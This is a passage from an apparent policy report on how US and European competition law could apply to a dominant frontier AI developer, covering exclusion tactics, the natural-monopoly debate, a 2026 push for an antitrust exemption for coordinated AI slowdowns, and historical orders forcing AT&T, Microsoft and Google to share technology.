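**It sells access and then cuts off rivals.** This looks more like *Aspen Skiing*. If the company had profitably sold its model to other software firms and stopped once they began to compete with it, those firms could argue that it was sacrificing income to destroy them. The company might reply that it needed the computing power for itself or feared that they would copy the model. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding start-up. Anthropic had no monopoly, and Windsurf could offer other models. A company with a long lead would take a greater legal risk by doing the same. It can avoid that risk by never selling access, so the law gives it a reason to be secretive.

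**It ties the model to cloud services.** Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. It can be illegal if the company has market power in the first product, the two products are separate, and the tie affects a substantial amount of business in the second. A company that let people use the best AI model only if they moved all their data to its cloud might well lose such a case. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, worries more about the reverse, in which companies that already dominate chips, cloud computing or operating systems use that position to take over AI services. These dominant companies could deny AI companies something they need (input foreclosure) or block their route to buyers (customer foreclosure).

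**The company buys up chips.** Buying a great many chips and using them is lawful, even if rivals run short. A plaintiff would need to show something more, such as a contract that forbids the main chipmaker to supply anyone else. If the company bought chips and left them in a warehouse, the plaintiff could argue that the purchase made no sense except to keep them from rivals. But a company whose AI does research could nearly always find a use for another chip. If the company bought a chipmaker, regulators could challenge the deal under merger law, which doesn't require them to prove that anyone has a monopoly yet.

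### The cases so far

Cases and investigations involving AI developers mostly concern conduct like this. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that their deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's software shut out other chatbots. In October 2025 ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, claiming that its exclusive deal to supply OpenAI's computing power had raised the price of ChatGPT.

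In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating Meta's new rules for WhatsApp, which barred rival AI assistants from the tools that let businesses reach the app's users. The same month, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rules in that country during its investigation. Such early action can help a start-up before it runs out of money.

In September 2025 the judge in the Google search monopoly case barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app as well as for its search engine. No court had found that Google had a monopoly in AI, but the judge could restrict the Gemini deals because Google had already broken the law in search. Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, cited the decision as a reason to write a more forward-looking policy.

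None of these cases treats having the best model as an offense. They are mostly about phones, messaging, search and cloud computing, where large companies already control something that AI developers need.

People disagree about whether officials should do more. Von Thun and Hanley (2024), in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, propose using competition law, merger control and newer digital rules to keep AI open to smaller companies. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* (2025), based on testimony to a House subcommittee, argues that AI is growing fast and highly competitive, so heavy enforcement would be premature.

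### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A law that bans only unfair means won't stop a company from coming to dominate AI by fair means. Some legal scholars think AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more. They therefore want to regulate AI companies more like railroads or electricity suppliers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a model costs $10 billion and answering everyone's questions costs another $5 billion. One company can serve the whole market for $15 billion. If two companies each train a model and share the customers equally, they spend $12.5 billion each, or $25 billion in total. If their models are equally good, competition also pushes the price down toward the cost of answering a question, and neither recovers its $10 billion. Investors who foresee this may refuse to fund the second company.

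Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two of the main supporters of regulation, look at the whole supply chain in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They cite estimates that Nvidia had 80% to 95% of the market for AI graphics chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made those chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, sold the machines needed to make the smallest ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Goldstein and Salib dispute the monopoly diagnosis, but only for general-purpose AI models.

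On the natural monopoly view, training becomes so expensive that competitors give up. Goldstein and Salib answer that only the very best model is expensive, and that an equally good one can be trained cheaply six months later. Each further gain in ability takes a much larger increase in computing power, so a rival with far less computing power isn't far behind. Training methods also become more efficient every year. If a second company can match the first model for $500 million, for example, it needs to recover only that amount, and it can stop the leader from charging very high prices.

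One company would still be cheaper than two in this case, at $15 billion rather than $15.5 billion. So the argument shows that a monopoly would be hard to keep, but doesn't quite show that AI isn't a natural monopoly. One of the sources for cheap training, a news report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model for $294,000, is also weaker than it looks. That figure covers only a late stage of training, on top of a base model that cost about $6 million.

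**User data.** A company with more users collects more data, which could improve its model and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib say this has mattered less since developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Progress then depends mainly on how good the practice environments are. This weakens the case that popular chatbots will stay ahead, but it doesn't help UberTool's rivals, because UberTool has no outside users and its model could build practice environments for its successor.

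In their essay, Goldstein and Salib count on companies that publish their models' weights to keep prices low. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that this is enough, because anyone who runs an open model still needs chips and usually rents them from one of the large cloud companies. The essay doesn't answer this objection because it sets chips and cloud computing aside. Both sides could be right if there is strong competition among models but very little among the companies that supply chips and cloud computing.

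Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that apply in advance, such as requirements to treat all customers equally, limits on owning several parts of the supply chain, price regulation in some places and publicly owned alternatives. They think antitrust suits are too slow and deal with only one company's conduct at a time, and that courts have narrowed the law over the past 40 years. They warn that waiting would give AI companies time to gain political power. Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now, even if some market power appeared, because they think the prospect of temporary monopoly profits encourages companies to innovate. They think price controls would be especially harmful.

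Their case against regulation is fairly strong while several companies are close together. It depends on followers catching up within about six months. Followers learn a lot from the models that leaders release, partly by studying and training on the models' answers. UberTool would give followers nothing to study. If its tools also sped up its own research, a six-month gap could contain far more progress than it does today.

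### When national security is at stake

An administration might decline to sue an AI leader because it wants the company strong. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy at OpenAI and was affiliated with an AI governance center at Oxford, studied how often security has affected American antitrust cases. O'Keefe, in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, collected twelve cases from about a century. He asked the same things about each one:

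- whether the conduct that worried security officials was also the conduct that raised antitrust concerns;
- whether the government sued or threatened to sue, or held back;
- whether the president was involved;
- whether security and economic reasons conflicted, and which prevailed.

In 1916 the US government used the Sherman Act to prosecute German agents who had stirred up labor trouble in arms factories and planned to bomb them. In 1940 it challenged an agreement between the American company Bausch & Lomb and the German company Carl Zeiss to stay out of each other's markets for optical instruments. Two years later it prosecuted Standard Oil, which had divided markets with the German chemical company I.G. Farben and given it processes for making rubber.

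O'Keefe concluded that security has influenced antitrust enforcement many times, but that the government has rarely used antitrust suits to pursue security goals unrelated to the conduct at issue. O'Keefe also concluded that when economic and security reasons have conflicted, the economic ones have come to matter more over time, and that the president often settles the conflict.

He found only one suit that served an unrelated goal, and it is an imperfect example. The government began a case against the United Fruit Company, a banana producer in Guatemala, for economic reasons, then held it back for foreign policy reasons. The government went ahead in July 1954, just after a coup there, when it wanted to look unfriendly to the company.

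The breakup of AT&T fits the growing weight of economics. In 1981 the defense secretary urged the Justice Department to drop its suit because the military relied on AT&T's network. The department continued the suit, and the company agreed to split up the next year. But O'Keefe calls his conclusions very uncertain. There are few cases, and he could include only those that other writers had discussed in some detail. If officials quietly decided not to sue a company because the military needed it, they may have left no public record.

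Events since then suggest the opposite. In 2025 the Justice Department settled its challenge to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks shortly before trial. Axios reported that intelligence officials had supported the deal because the merged company could compete better with China's Huawei.

Political appointees have also taken closer control of antitrust cases. In 2026 Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. He later said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. Such control makes it easier for a president to protect or threaten an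 AI company.

Security concerns could also affect the remedy if a company loses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security*, a research project on remedies, warns that a breakup or a requirement to share data could accidentally disrupt systems that the military relies on. Even if a president holds back the Justice Department, states, competitors and customers can bring their own suits.

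### The request for an exemption

Section 1 of the Sherman Act poses a different risk to AI developers because it covers agreements between companies. A company can slow down its own research whenever it likes, but if it agrees with its competitors that they will all slow down, they may be breaking the law.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this group. The features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the companies had made an agreement.

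Safety may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. A court might treat a catastrophic AI risk differently, but a company that relied on this could face years of litigation and triple damages.

Most cooperation on safety carries less risk than a pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists other forms, such as testing each other's models, reporting accidents and sharing computing power for safety work. In March 2026 he proposed in Lawfare that Congress protect such work, perhaps by copying the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

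On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination between governments. Amodei wrote that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

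The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. But according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argued that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accepted that each company could slow down alone or ask the government for rules. Their evidence included the public statements of September 12 and a July statement by senior employees of several companies. The subscribers will need to prove that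 the companies made an agreement, since competitors are free to praise the same idea in public.

Congress had already considered a narrower change. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to protect cooperation on security risks. Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

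The request met strong opposition in September. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name", according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

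*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" but proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

The critics have a point about a joint slowdown. If every company slows down by the same amount, the agreement protects the leader from being overtaken. Amodei himself presented it as an advantage that companies could do safety work without losing their commercial position. This is a good reason to let someone other than the companies set the terms, though it doesn't show that the safety concerns are insincere. The objection is weaker against sharing test results or warnings about dangerous behavior, which would leave the companies free to compete.

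Many lawyers think this kind of sharing needs no exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, pointed out that airlines already share sensitive safety information. Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November poll, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One expert recalled that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition.

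A law that required every company to slow down would largely avoid the problem, as Felstead notes, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Amodei moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would also bind a company that was far ahead and had made no agreements, which neither section of the Sherman Act does.

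## What happened when dominant companies were made to share their technology

Courts and governments have often ordered companies to share technology, after a competition case or under wartime powers. The results have depended heavily on what the company had to share, who could receive it, and whether the recipients could use it.

### AT&T's patents

In the 1950s AT&T and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, controlled 98% of the facilities for long-distance telephone service in the United States and 85% of those for local service. The companies that ran the network bought all their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric. Bell Labs did the system's research, and its scientists had invented the transistor in 1947.

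The government sued in January 1949, claiming that the Bell System shut out other equipment makers by using exclusive contracts and refusing to license patents. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents to anyone for a reasonable fee.

The government got only the patent licenses from its antitrust case against Bell. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied for the company. With the department's support, Bell had the case frozen in 1952 because of the Korean War. President Eisenhower's attorney general asked Bell to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". Bell offered to license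 its patents, and the two sides settled in January 1956 through a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and can enforce.

The decree covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Bell had to license them free to any applicant except RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which already had exchange agreements with it. Bell could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents. The decree also barred Bell from every business except telecommunications.

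A patent already describes the invention in public, so the decree gave companies permission to use the inventions but no secret information about them. Some had already paid for practical instruction. In April 1952, while the lawsuit was pending, Bell Labs taught engineers from about 40 companies how to make transistors. Each company had paid $25,000 as an advance on royalties.

Watzinger and his three co-authors wanted to know whether other inventors built more on Bell's patents because of the decree. New patents have to cite the earlier ones they build on, even when the license is free, so the economists counted citations. For each Bell patent published before 1949, they looked for patents from other owners with the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others.

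From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited Bell's patents and the comparison patents about equally. In 1955, after Bell had offered to license its patents, they began to cite Bell's more. The difference disappeared around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, the decree raised citations by 17%, or about 1,000 in total. Watzinger and colleagues roughly estimated that the extra inventions were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, older companies.

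The economists found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about, although 42% of the patents were in that field. A new company could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but it had almost nobody to sell telephones to. Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Bell didn't control the customers in other industries, and the decree barred it from entering them.

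Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, partly because patent examiners add some of them, and the estimates for single years are imprecise. But the two groups matched closely before 1955, so it is hard to attribute the later rise to anything but the decree. The journal version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), also reports a lasting rise in innovation that occurred only outside telecommunications.

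Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, believed the lawsuit let the independent American semiconductor industry get started. So the decree may have done a lot of good while failing at its main purpose. Sharing UberTool's technology could similarly help people in fields the company ignored, but accountants would still struggle if UberTool already had their customers or most of the available chips.

### Microsoft's interfaces

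To connect their products with Windows, Microsoft's competitors needed interface information, which is different from source code.

Suppose an office has Windows computers and keeps its shared files on a server. When someone opens a file, the computer sends the server a message containing the user's name, the file's name and other details in a fixed order, and the server must answer in a fixed form. Interface information describes these messages. A competitor that has it can write its own server software that gives the right answers by its own methods. The source code is the program Microsoft wrote to produce those answers. A competitor that had it could see how Microsoft's server works inside, but would have to work out the rules for the messages from a huge amount of code, and could not legally copy that code without a license.

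In the American case, a judge ordered the breakup of Microsoft in June 2000, an appeals court overturned the order a year later, and the Justice Department settled in November 2001. The judgment that a court approved in 2002 required Microsoft to disclose to other companies the interfaces that its own browser and similar programs used to work with Windows. Microsoft also had to license, on reasonable terms, the rules by which Windows computers exchanged messages with its servers. Only a three-member technical committee could read the source code, in confidence, to check that Microsoft was complying.

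Microsoft documented the server messages so poorly that it had to start rewriting the documentation in 2006. The court's oversight was due to end in 2007 but lasted until May 2011.

The same problem led to a longer dispute in Europe. Sun Microsystems, which made server software, complained to the European Commission in December 1998 after Microsoft refused to give it interface information. In March 2004 the Commission ruled that Microsoft had abused its dominance. It fined the company €497 million, partly for tying its media player to Windows, and gave it 120 days to supply complete and accurate interface information to makers of competing office servers. The Commission said it was not asking for source code.

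The computer scientist the Commission appointed to check the documents Microsoft supplied concluded that programmers could not build a working product from them. In January 2006 Microsoft offered to license the relevant Windows source code instead. The Commission replied that code was no substitute for a usable description. Developers of free software also worried that reading the code would expose them to copyright claims if they later wrote something similar. Source code may therefore be easier for a company to provide than good documentation, and less useful to its competitors.

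In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft another €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each day of delay. The two sides then argued about the price of the secret interface information. Microsoft had first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's revenue from products using it, and more for a patent license. In October 2007, a month after a European court upheld the 2004 decision, Microsoft agreed to charge a one-time fee of €10,000 for the information. The Commission fined it €899 million for its earlier prices, and a court later reduced that fine to €860 million. The three fines came to about €1.64 billion.

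The order eventually helped at least one competitor. The developers of Samba, a free program that lets other computers share files with Windows machines, obtained the documents in December 2007 through a nonprofit that paid the fee. Two months later, Microsoft published about 30,000 pages of interface documentation online for anyone to read. Samba's developers used Microsoft's documentation in developing a version, released in 2012, that could replace the Microsoft server that manages users and passwords on an office network.

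The order came too late to matter much for Sun. Sun had settled its disputes with Microsoft in April 2004 for nearly $2 billion, and Oracle bought the company in 2010. There is no comparison like the one for Bell's patents that could show how much the order changed the server market.

### Google's search data

Search engines improve by recording what people search for and which results they choose. Google has far more of these records than anyone else. In a week's sample of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

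In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search. Google had paid phone makers, browser companies and mobile carriers under exclusive agreements to make it the default search engine. The agreements covered about half of all American searches, so they also kept competitors from collecting data. Mehta explained his choice of remedies in September 2025, in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025).

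The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued in December, requires Google to provide three things:

- **Facts about its index of the web.** For each page, competitors get the address, the dates when Google first found it and last visited it, a spam score and a few other details. They get these once.
- **Records of what users did.** These are the data that Google used to build two systems called GLUE and RankEmbed. Google has to supply them at least twice, after adding privacy protections.
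- **Search results and text ads.** For five years, competitors can show their own users results and ads that come from Google. In the first year, they can use Google's results for up to 40% of their American searches. The limit then falls, so that they have to build their own search engines.

Google may charge only the extra cost of supplying the data. It provides the results and ads on roughly its normal commercial terms. A company qualifies if it meets security standards and shows that it plans to invest and compete. It cannot sell the data and may use them only for search, search ads or a generative AI product.

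Under the judgment, competitors get user data they can use to build a search engine, but not algorithms, ranking signals or "post-trained LLMs", meaning language models trained further after their first stage. As in the Microsoft case, a technical committee may study the source code in confidence.

Mehta refused the strongest requests. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, which he thought would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", and he did not make it promise to sell Android if competition failed to recover. He also let Google keep paying phone and browser makers to be the default, as long as the agreements were not exclusive and lasted no more than a year. Without those payments, he thought, these companies could lose so much money that they would innovate less or charge customers more.

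In rejecting the sale of Chrome, the judge followed a precedent that requires stronger proof that illegal conduct helped preserve the monopoly when the remedy is more drastic. Google had broken the law, but it had also hired good engineers and built the best search engine. A company that got most of its AI lead through better research could therefore lose an antitrust case and still keep most of its technology.

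No witness at the first trial called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta wanted to stop Google from using its position in search to dominate chatbots, so he let AI companies qualify for the shared data. AI also made him less willing to ban Google's payments for default positions, because he thought AI companies, unlike the older search companies, had enough money to compete with Google for those positions.

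OpenAI, one likely beneficiary, estimated that it had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024. An order that weakens one dominant company can strengthen another if the judge defines the recipients broadly.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing until the appeals court ruled. It argued that if it shared its trade secrets and then won the appeal, it could not recover them, according to The Sunday Guardian. In May Mehta called the request premature because the license terms, privacy safeguards and list of recipients were still "far from established", according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. Google can ask again later.

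Google's appeal challenges both the remedies and the finding that it broke the law, in a case the government first brought in 2020. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in October, the US Department of Justice asks the court to reconsider a ban on payments but no longer seeks the sale of Chrome. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google also told the trial court that enforcers wanted measures beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

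In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymized data about searches, rankings, views and clicks, starting in January 2027 (Davison, 2026, *Europe requires Google to share data*). The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act, so it didn't have to prove that Google had excluded anyone. Competing search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). Google failed to get most of the unique searches removed from the data. Small competitors are least likely to have seen these searches, which are also the most likely to identify a person.

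### Patents in wartime

Governments have moved much faster to get companies to share technology in wartime. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, two companies, Wright-Martin and Curtiss, held the main American aircraft patents. Wright-Martin, which owned the Wright brothers' patent, had asked other manufacturers for 5% of the price of every aircraft and at least $10,000 a year. Curtiss had been fighting the Wright patent in court for years.

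Congress had voted $1 million in March so that the government could buy the patents or take them with compensation. Under this pressure, the manufacturers agreed in July to pool their patents. Any member could use all of them for $200 per aircraft, and most of the money went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss until each had received $2 million. The government halved the fee in 1918 after public criticism.

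American factories built about 400 aircraft in 1916 and about 14,000 in 1918. Much of this growth came from military orders, so it is weak evidence that the patent pool helped. Ron Katznelson and John Howells argue that the patents never seriously blocked production, and that the government used its power as the main buyer to push down the price of the inventions. Whether or not they are right, the owners were paid and kept their patents.

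Owners in enemy countries got much worse terms. The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let American companies use patents that belonged to enemy nationals. The government later seized thousands of these patents, and in 1919 it sold more than 4,500 of them, mostly chemical patents, to the new Chemical Foundation for about $250,000. The foundation licensed them to American companies.

Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena studied the effect in *Compulsory Licensing: Evidence from the Trading with the Enemy Act* (2012). They divided nearly 130,000 US chemical patents granted from 1875 to 1939 into narrow technical categories, then compared categories in which American companies had licensed at least one enemy patent with those in which they had licensed none. After the war, patenting by American inventors rose about 20% more in the categories with licensed patents.

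American companies chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena got similar results from methods meant to correct for this. The effect took years to appear and was strongest in the 1930s. A license to use a German patent did not give American chemists the practical knowledge needed to run a factory like those in Germany. DuPont struggled for years to make good dyes and hired chemists from Germany in the early 1920s to help.

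### What companies have actually had to share

| Case | What others received | Who could have it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1956 | Permission to use 7,820 patents | Any applicant except three companies that already had agreements | Free |
| Microsoft, United States | Interface information | Software and server makers | Free for some interfaces, a reasonable fee for others |
| Microsoft, Europe | Documentation of server interfaces | Makers of competing servers | €10,000, after years of dispute |
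| Google, United States | Facts about web pages, user data, search results and ads | Competitors that meet the court's conditions | Marginal cost for data, commercial terms for the rest |
| Aircraft pool, 1917 | Permission to use aircraft patents | Members of the pool | $200 per aircraft, later $100 |
| Enemy patents | Permission to use seized patents | American companies | License fees |

Governments have often made dominant companies share patents, and sometimes interfaces or data. A patent order is easy to write because the invention is already public. An interface order is harder to enforce, but it lets the company keep the program itself. Both let a judge help competitors without deciding how they should build their products.

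Orders to give a competitor the source code of a whole product are rare. In one example from 2010, the Justice Department let Ticketmaster merge with the concert promoter Live Nation on the condition that Ticketmaster offer its ticketing system, including a copy of the source code, to one competitor, AEG. AEG instead built its ticketing business with another software company, apparently because it preferred to work with a partner that wanted its business rather than run an old system designed by its main competitor.

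None of these orders made a company publish its source code. Microsoft's 30,000 pages are the nearest case, but they described interfaces, and Microsoft chose to publish them under pressure from regulators. Publication is unattractive to courts because it permanently destroys a trade secret, even if the company later wins its appeal. It would also help people who had no plan to compete.

Judges have been even less willing to split up technology companies. In September 2026 a Virginia judge ordered Google to open up its advertising technology to competitors but rejected a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. By then, American enforcers had failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. If an AI leader loses an antitrust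 case, forced sharing is therefore a more realistic result than a breakup. But the precedents suggest that the company would have to share patents, interfaces or data with approved competitors, not its model's weights.

### Do sharing orders discourage research?

The main argument against these orders is that they may weaken investment, a concern the Supreme Court raised in *Trinko*. In an invented example, a research project costs $10 billion and has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the company earns $30 billion, or $16 billion if a court makes it share the result. The project would earn $15 billion on average without sharing but only $8 billion with it, so a company that expects a sharing order is likely to decide against investing.

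With no risk of an order, the project is worth $15 billion on average, so the company goes ahead. If success is certain to bring an order, the project is worth $8 billion, and the company drops it. If the company thinks there is a 20% chance of an order, the project is still worth $13.6 billion. In this example, the company keeps investing unless it thinks an order is more than about 71% likely.

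People often cite the decline of Bell Labs as evidence for this argument. AT&T's telephone monopoly funded Bell Labs, which was perhaps the best industrial laboratory in the world. The lab lost this secure income after the breakup of AT&T in 1984. It shrank, especially after AT&T spun off its equipment business in 1996, and lost its lead in telecommunications research.

But the decline followed a breakup, not an order to share. Bell Labs continued to do well for decades after a 1956 decree required it to license its patents. Its scientists helped develop the laser, discovered the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and wrote the Unix operating system. AT&T's share price had risen about 11% more than expected in early 1954, as a mild settlement became likely. Watzinger and colleagues found that Bell built less on its own patents after the decree, but other companies' extra work more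 than made up for it.

Bell also had an unusual reason to keep spending on research. Regulators set its telephone prices to cover its costs and give it a fair return, so it could recover much of that spending from customers. An AI company has no such guarantee and might cut its research more sharply.

Even the effect of the breakup is disputed. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, two of the economists who studied the 1956 decree, later found that American patenting in telecommunications rose after the breakup because companies outside the Bell System patented more. Other large corporate laboratories, such as RCA's, also declined, though no court broke up their owners. The country may still have lost something that patents don't measure, since Bell Labs did basic research that a smaller company might never have funded.

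The enemy patents are a more direct test, because German companies lost control of their American patents and received almost nothing for them. Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Petra Moser reported in 2017 that German invention rose by about 28% in the fields where American companies had taken licenses, relative to other fields. One possible reason is that the German companies faced stronger competitors and had to keep ahead of them. But they had lost their patents because of a war, and had little reason to expect the same to happen to their next inventions.

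The aircraft pool worked differently, because its members had to share future patents too. In 1972 the Justice Department sued to end it, arguing that members had less reason to compete in research if each could use the others' results. The pool closed in 1975. An order that covers only existing technology, as the free licenses did in 1956, avoids most of this problem. But it becomes less useful to competitors every year, especially if the leader improves its technology quickly.

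## What forced disclosure would mean for an AI model

When courts have forced dominant companies to share something, it has usually been patents, interfaces or data. An order against the leader in general AI could go further and cover the model itself. But *Unbundling AI Openness* explains that "open" is harder to define for an AI system than for ordinary software. The order would therefore have to specify which parts the company must share and with whom.

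This table gives rough judgments of how much of the leader's technical advantage would pass to others in each case.

| What the company discloses | To a regulator in confidence | To licensed rivals | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | None | A little, since they still have to train a model | A little, but to many more companies |
| Model weights | None, unless someone steals them | Most of the model's present ability, if they have the chips to run it | The same, for anyone with the chips, and permanently |
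| Training data | None | Some, after they train a model on it | Some, but publication could break copyright and privacy law |
| Methods and records of experiments | None | A lot, including help with later models | A lot, including to foreign rivals |
| Test results | None | Very little | Very little |
| Access through an interface | None | Use of the model, and some of its ability if they train on its answers | The same, as with AI services now on sale |

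The main risk of disclosure to a regulator is theft, because every extra copy of the weights is another target. Officials can reduce this risk by running their tests on the company's own computers.

Licensed rivals would be harder to police. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. A court could threaten heavier penalties than Meta did, but a single leak would still make a limited disclosure public.

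Methods would help rivals the longest, but they are the hardest part to get by court order. Much of the knowledge is in employees' heads, and a company can explain badly what it doesn't want to share, as Microsoft did in its interface documents.

Test results mainly show rivals what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that had learned to reason at length before answering, and published its scores but little about its methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so it is unclear how much the announcement helped.

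### What a rival could do with one model

DeepSeek published the weights of an earlier model, V3, in December 2024, with a report that gave unusually precise costs. The model has 671 billion weights, most of them stored in one byte each, so the files take up about 700 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy them in about ten minutes.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about eight weeks. It estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs. Running the finished model takes far less hardware. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 chips can hold the model's weights, with room for the text it is working on. Renting them at the same rate would cost $768 a day.

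A rival with only the training code would still have to pay for the eight-week training run, which may fail. For the same money, a rival with the weights could rent the 16 chips needed to run the model for almost 20 years.

But 16 chips can serve only a small number of users. Over one day in early 2025, DeepSeek used an average of about 1,800 chips to answer questions with V3 and R1. At that rate, it would spend as much on answering questions every 64 days as it had on the training run. A rival with 16 chips would have less than 1% of that capacity.

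If UberTool had a million chips and had to give its model's weights to a rival with 50,000, the rival could run only a twentieth as many copies of the model, and UberTool would probably finish the next model first. An order that also gave rivals computing time would therefore help them much more than one that gave them only the weights.

V3 was also cheap to train. Slawson cites an estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $100 million to train. The best models now cost much more, so a rival would save more by getting their weights than by getting V3's.

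### Trade secrets and compensation in the United States

The law protects weights mainly as trade secrets. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents cover only some AI inventions. A trade secret is protected only while it stays secret, so a company would no longer have a secret to sell if the government published its weights. AT&T, by contrast, still owned its patents after the 1956 consent decree.

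The Fifth Amendment says the government may not take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property in this sense. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, which it had to submit to the government to get them registered. The law let the government use these data when it assessed competitors' products, and publish some of them. The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

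- **Before October 1972** the law made no promise of secrecy for such data, so disclosing them took nothing that Monsanto could reasonably expect to keep.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978** companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosure could be a taking.
- **After that** the law announced the disclosure rules in advance, and Monsanto accepted them in exchange for permission to sell.

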